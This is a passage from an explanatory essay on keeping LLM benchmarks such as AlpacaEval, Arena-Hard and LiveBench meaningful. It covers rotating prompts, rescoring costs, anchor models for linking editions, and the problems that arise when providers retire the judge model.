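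The fall in the average isn't evidence of overfitting to the old questions either. Replacing the easiest tasks should lower scores even if no developer has tuned a model on the test. A single hard task could explain the whole drop. The first update added a spatial reasoning task to a category with two other tasks, so it counts for a third of that category, or 1/18 of the total score. If models scored about 22 points lower on it than on the other two, the average would fall by 1.2 points.

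Programming contests provide clearer evidence because every problem has a publication date. White and colleagues cite research by Roberts and others in which models did far worse on problems from the Codeforces website published after the models' training data ended. On older problems, a model's success was closely related to how often the problem appeared on GitHub. LiveBench's maintainers could run a similar test with the misspelling task, because the same program can produce new questions of about the same difficulty. They would compare models released before and after the old questions became public.

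### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Organisers can also renew open-ended prompts if users keep supplying them. BenchBuilder, an automated pipeline, selected Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations. It groups users' prompts by topic, uses a language model to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific or requiring specialist knowledge, and takes the test prompts from the groups that score highest. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the pipeline, presents it as a way to build evolving benchmarks with minimal human effort. The paper puts the cost of evaluating a model at $20, or 4 cents a prompt, compared with about 1.2 cents on AlpacaEval.

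New editions have been rare, even though the pipeline makes new prompts easy to select. Arena-Hard-v2 followed in 2025, and researchers were still using it in 2026. The pace is probably slow because every model has to answer the new prompts and the old scores become much less useful for comparison.

### What a new edition of AlpacaEval would need

Before AlpacaEval's maintainers could replace its prompts, they would need the baseline model's answer to each new one. Generating 805 answers is a small job as long as that model is still available.

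The regression's difficulty numbers, γ_x, take more work, because the maintainers can't estimate them until many models have answered the new prompts. With 120 models and 805 prompts, the judge has to make

120 × 805 = 96,600 comparisons.

At AlpacaEval's stated cost of less than $10 a model, this comes to less than $1,200 an edition, not counting the cost of generating the answers. If the answers average 500 tokens, about as long as the current baseline's, the models have to write 48 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, that adds $480. Reasoning models would cost more because they write at length before they answer.

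The maintainers could also follow LiveBench's plan and replace a sixth of the prompts each month. Evaluating 120 models on 134 new prompts would take 16,080 comparisons and cost less than $200. After six months, the total cost would be the same as for replacing all the prompts at once.

A smaller group of models would probably be enough. For models that win about half of their comparisons, each verdict contributes 0.25 to the statistical information about γ_x. With M models, the standard error of one prompt's difficulty is therefore about

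1/√(0.25 · M) = 2/√M logits,

which is 0.18 for 120 models and 0.32 for 40. The extra error shouldn't matter much, because the model term θ still adjusts until the average prediction matches the average verdict. Noisy difficulty numbers mainly make the regression less precise. Using 40 models would cut the cost of judging to less than $400.

The maintainers can't tell from the joint regression whether a new set of prompts is harder or the models answering it are weaker, however many models take part. This is because adding 0.3 to every γ_x and subtracting 0.3 from every model's θ leaves the predictions unchanged. To separate the two, they need some models that have answered both the old and the new prompts.

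### Anchor models

An anchor model is kept exactly the same and scored on both editions. If its score changes, the test must have changed. The anchors therefore show how much of another model's change in score comes from the test.

The hypothetical model from earlier would win 30% of comparisons on merit but scores 48.8% after tuning, a gain of 0.8 logits. Suppose 0.3 logits of this gain come from tuning to the old prompts and 0.5 from habits that raise its score with the old judge but not with a new one. The new edition has new prompts and a new judge but keeps the same baseline. The table gives LC win rates in percent for three anchors and the tuned model.

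| Model | Old prompts, old judge | New prompts, old judge | New prompts, new judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor A | 30.0 | 24.1 | 34.4 |
| Anchor B | 50.0 | 42.6 | 55.0 |
| Anchor C | 20.0 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| Tuned model | 48.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

When only the prompts change, every anchor loses 0.3 logits, so the baseline is harder to beat on the new prompts. The tuned model loses 0.6, and the extra 0.3 is the prompt shift. Changing the judge then raises each anchor by 0.5 logits but doesn't change the tuned model's score. Relative to the anchors, then, the old judge rated the tuned model 0.5 logits higher than the new one does. The anchors can't show which judge is closer to people's preferences, so human verdicts are still needed.

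A reader who saw only the two published editions (the first and last columns of scores) could work out that the tuned model had lost 0.8 logits relative to the anchors, but not how much of the loss came from the prompts and how much from the judge.

The shifts would differ more between real anchors. With three anchors, 805 prompts in each edition and a correlation of 0.5 between models' verdicts, the standard error of a prompt shift is about 0.08 logits. A shift of 0.3 would be clearly detectable, but one of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

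Anchors also only correct for changes that affect all models alike. If the new edition contains more programming requests, a model that is good at it will gain on the anchors without having improved. The maintainers can prevent this by keeping the share of each topic fixed, or by giving each topic a fixed weight, as LiveBench does with its categories.

Anchor models are still useful with partial rotation. The prompts that remain in the test also connect one edition to the next, but developers have had time to tune models on them. If many models have inflated scores on the old prompts, the new prompts will look harder than they are, and a correction for difficulty will restore some of the inflation. Anchor models that predate the old prompts avoid this problem.

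### When a provider withdraws the judge

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, as its judge and baseline. A mid-2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for the model: 26 March 2026, from a September 2025 notice, and 23 October 2026, from an April 2026 notice. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user writes that the model had already gone in March, and later lists October as the date for fine-tuned versions only. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns. Whichever date was right, developers can almost certainly no longer use the official judge through OpenAI's standard service, though OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

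The existing leaderboard remains available because AlpacaEval stores the baseline's answers and the judge's verdicts. But developers can't score new models on the old scale, and the baseline can't answer new prompts, so the next edition needs a new judge and a new baseline even if the maintainers hadn't planned to change them.

Without the old judge, the example above would lack its middle column of scores, because nobody could obtain that judge's verdicts on answers to the new prompts. The maintainers could instead have the new judge compare the stored answers to the old prompts. Anchor A would rise from 30.0% to 41.4%, while the tuned model would stay at 48.8%. This gives the same difference of 0.5 logits between the judges, and the remaining changes must come from the prompts. The method assumes that changing the judge has the same effect on both sets of prompts. If the baseline also changes,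 the new baseline has to answer the old prompts, and the comparison then measures the combined effect of the new judge and baseline.

A replacement from the same provider may not last long. In September 2025 OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 to replace gpt-4-1106-preview. It now plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Both dates are less than ten months after the earlier of the judge's two shutdown dates. OpenAI may retire models with "preview" in their names with about two weeks' notice, which leaves little time to rescore a leaderboard. An open-weight judge and baseline, like HREF's, would remain available for as long as someone kept a copy.

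The problem is worse if a platform replaces the judge but keeps the old name. On the automation platform Make, requests to gpt-4-1106-preview have gone to GPT-4.1 since 26 March 2026, although users may still see the old name in their settings, according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. On its *model retirements* page, Microsoft announced a similar automatic upgrade on Azure, to a version of GPT-4o, starting no earlier than March 2025. A developer using such a service as a judge could mistake a change of judge for an improvement in the model. With the judges in the example, Anchor A would appear to gain more than 11 points on the old prompts. Rescoring one anchor before each use and comparing the result with its stored verdicts would reveal a substitution with an effect this large.

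Providers can withdraw anchors too. Suppose Anchor B is no longer available when the new edition comes out. The three anchors averaged 33.3% on the old edition, while A and C average 28.9% on the new one. The new edition looks harder, even though A and C both scored higher on it than on the old one. To avoid this, the maintainers should compare each anchor only with its own earlier score.

If all the original anchors disappear, the maintainers can connect distant editions only through the ones in between, and each connection adds error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard error of 0.08 logits, five connections give a combined standard error of 0.18 logits, or about 4.5 percentage points near a win rate of 50%. Open-weight anchors avoid this problem because the maintainers can always run them again.

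### What new prompts leave unchanged

Partial rotation leaves most of the test exposed at any given time. If a sixth of the prompts are new and the hypothetical model gains its full 0.8 logits on the rest by tuning to them, its score is

(5/6) · 48.8% + (1/6) · 30% = 45.7%.

Rotation has removed only about three of the nearly 19 points of inflation. Scoring the model on the new prompts alone would remove all of it, but with 134 prompts the standard error is four points. Replacing every prompt would remove the inflation without reducing the number of prompts, provided the operator scores all the models before releasing the new set.

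A developer can also prepare for prompts that don't exist yet. LiveBench's misspelling task will use different abstracts next month, but the instructions and the kinds of error may be the same. Training on such tasks teaches a skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the category "language" suggests. If a test is built from Arena conversations, the developer can train on earlier conversations, as in the Cohere experiment, and expect much of the gain to carry over to the next edition.

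Replacing the prompts, like hiding them, doesn't stop a model from exploiting the judge's preferences. Changing the judge at the same time would help, but the maintainers would need the extra comparisons described above to explain the change in scores.

Automatic selection can also make the prompts less like what people ask. BenchBuilder looks for demanding, specific requests, which help to distinguish strong models, but this leaves out many ordinary requests. If a language model writes the prompts, they could drift further, towards requests that are easy to generate and unlike anything users type. Anchors can't detect this drift if the new prompts are about equally hard for all models.

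The maintainers could check for drift as AlpacaFarm's developers did, by comparing models' results on the test with their results on real prompts. At AlpacaEval's price, judging 11 models' answers to 200 recent user prompts would cost less than $30 an edition. Ideally, users would let the maintainers release the prompts afterwards so that others could repeat the comparison.
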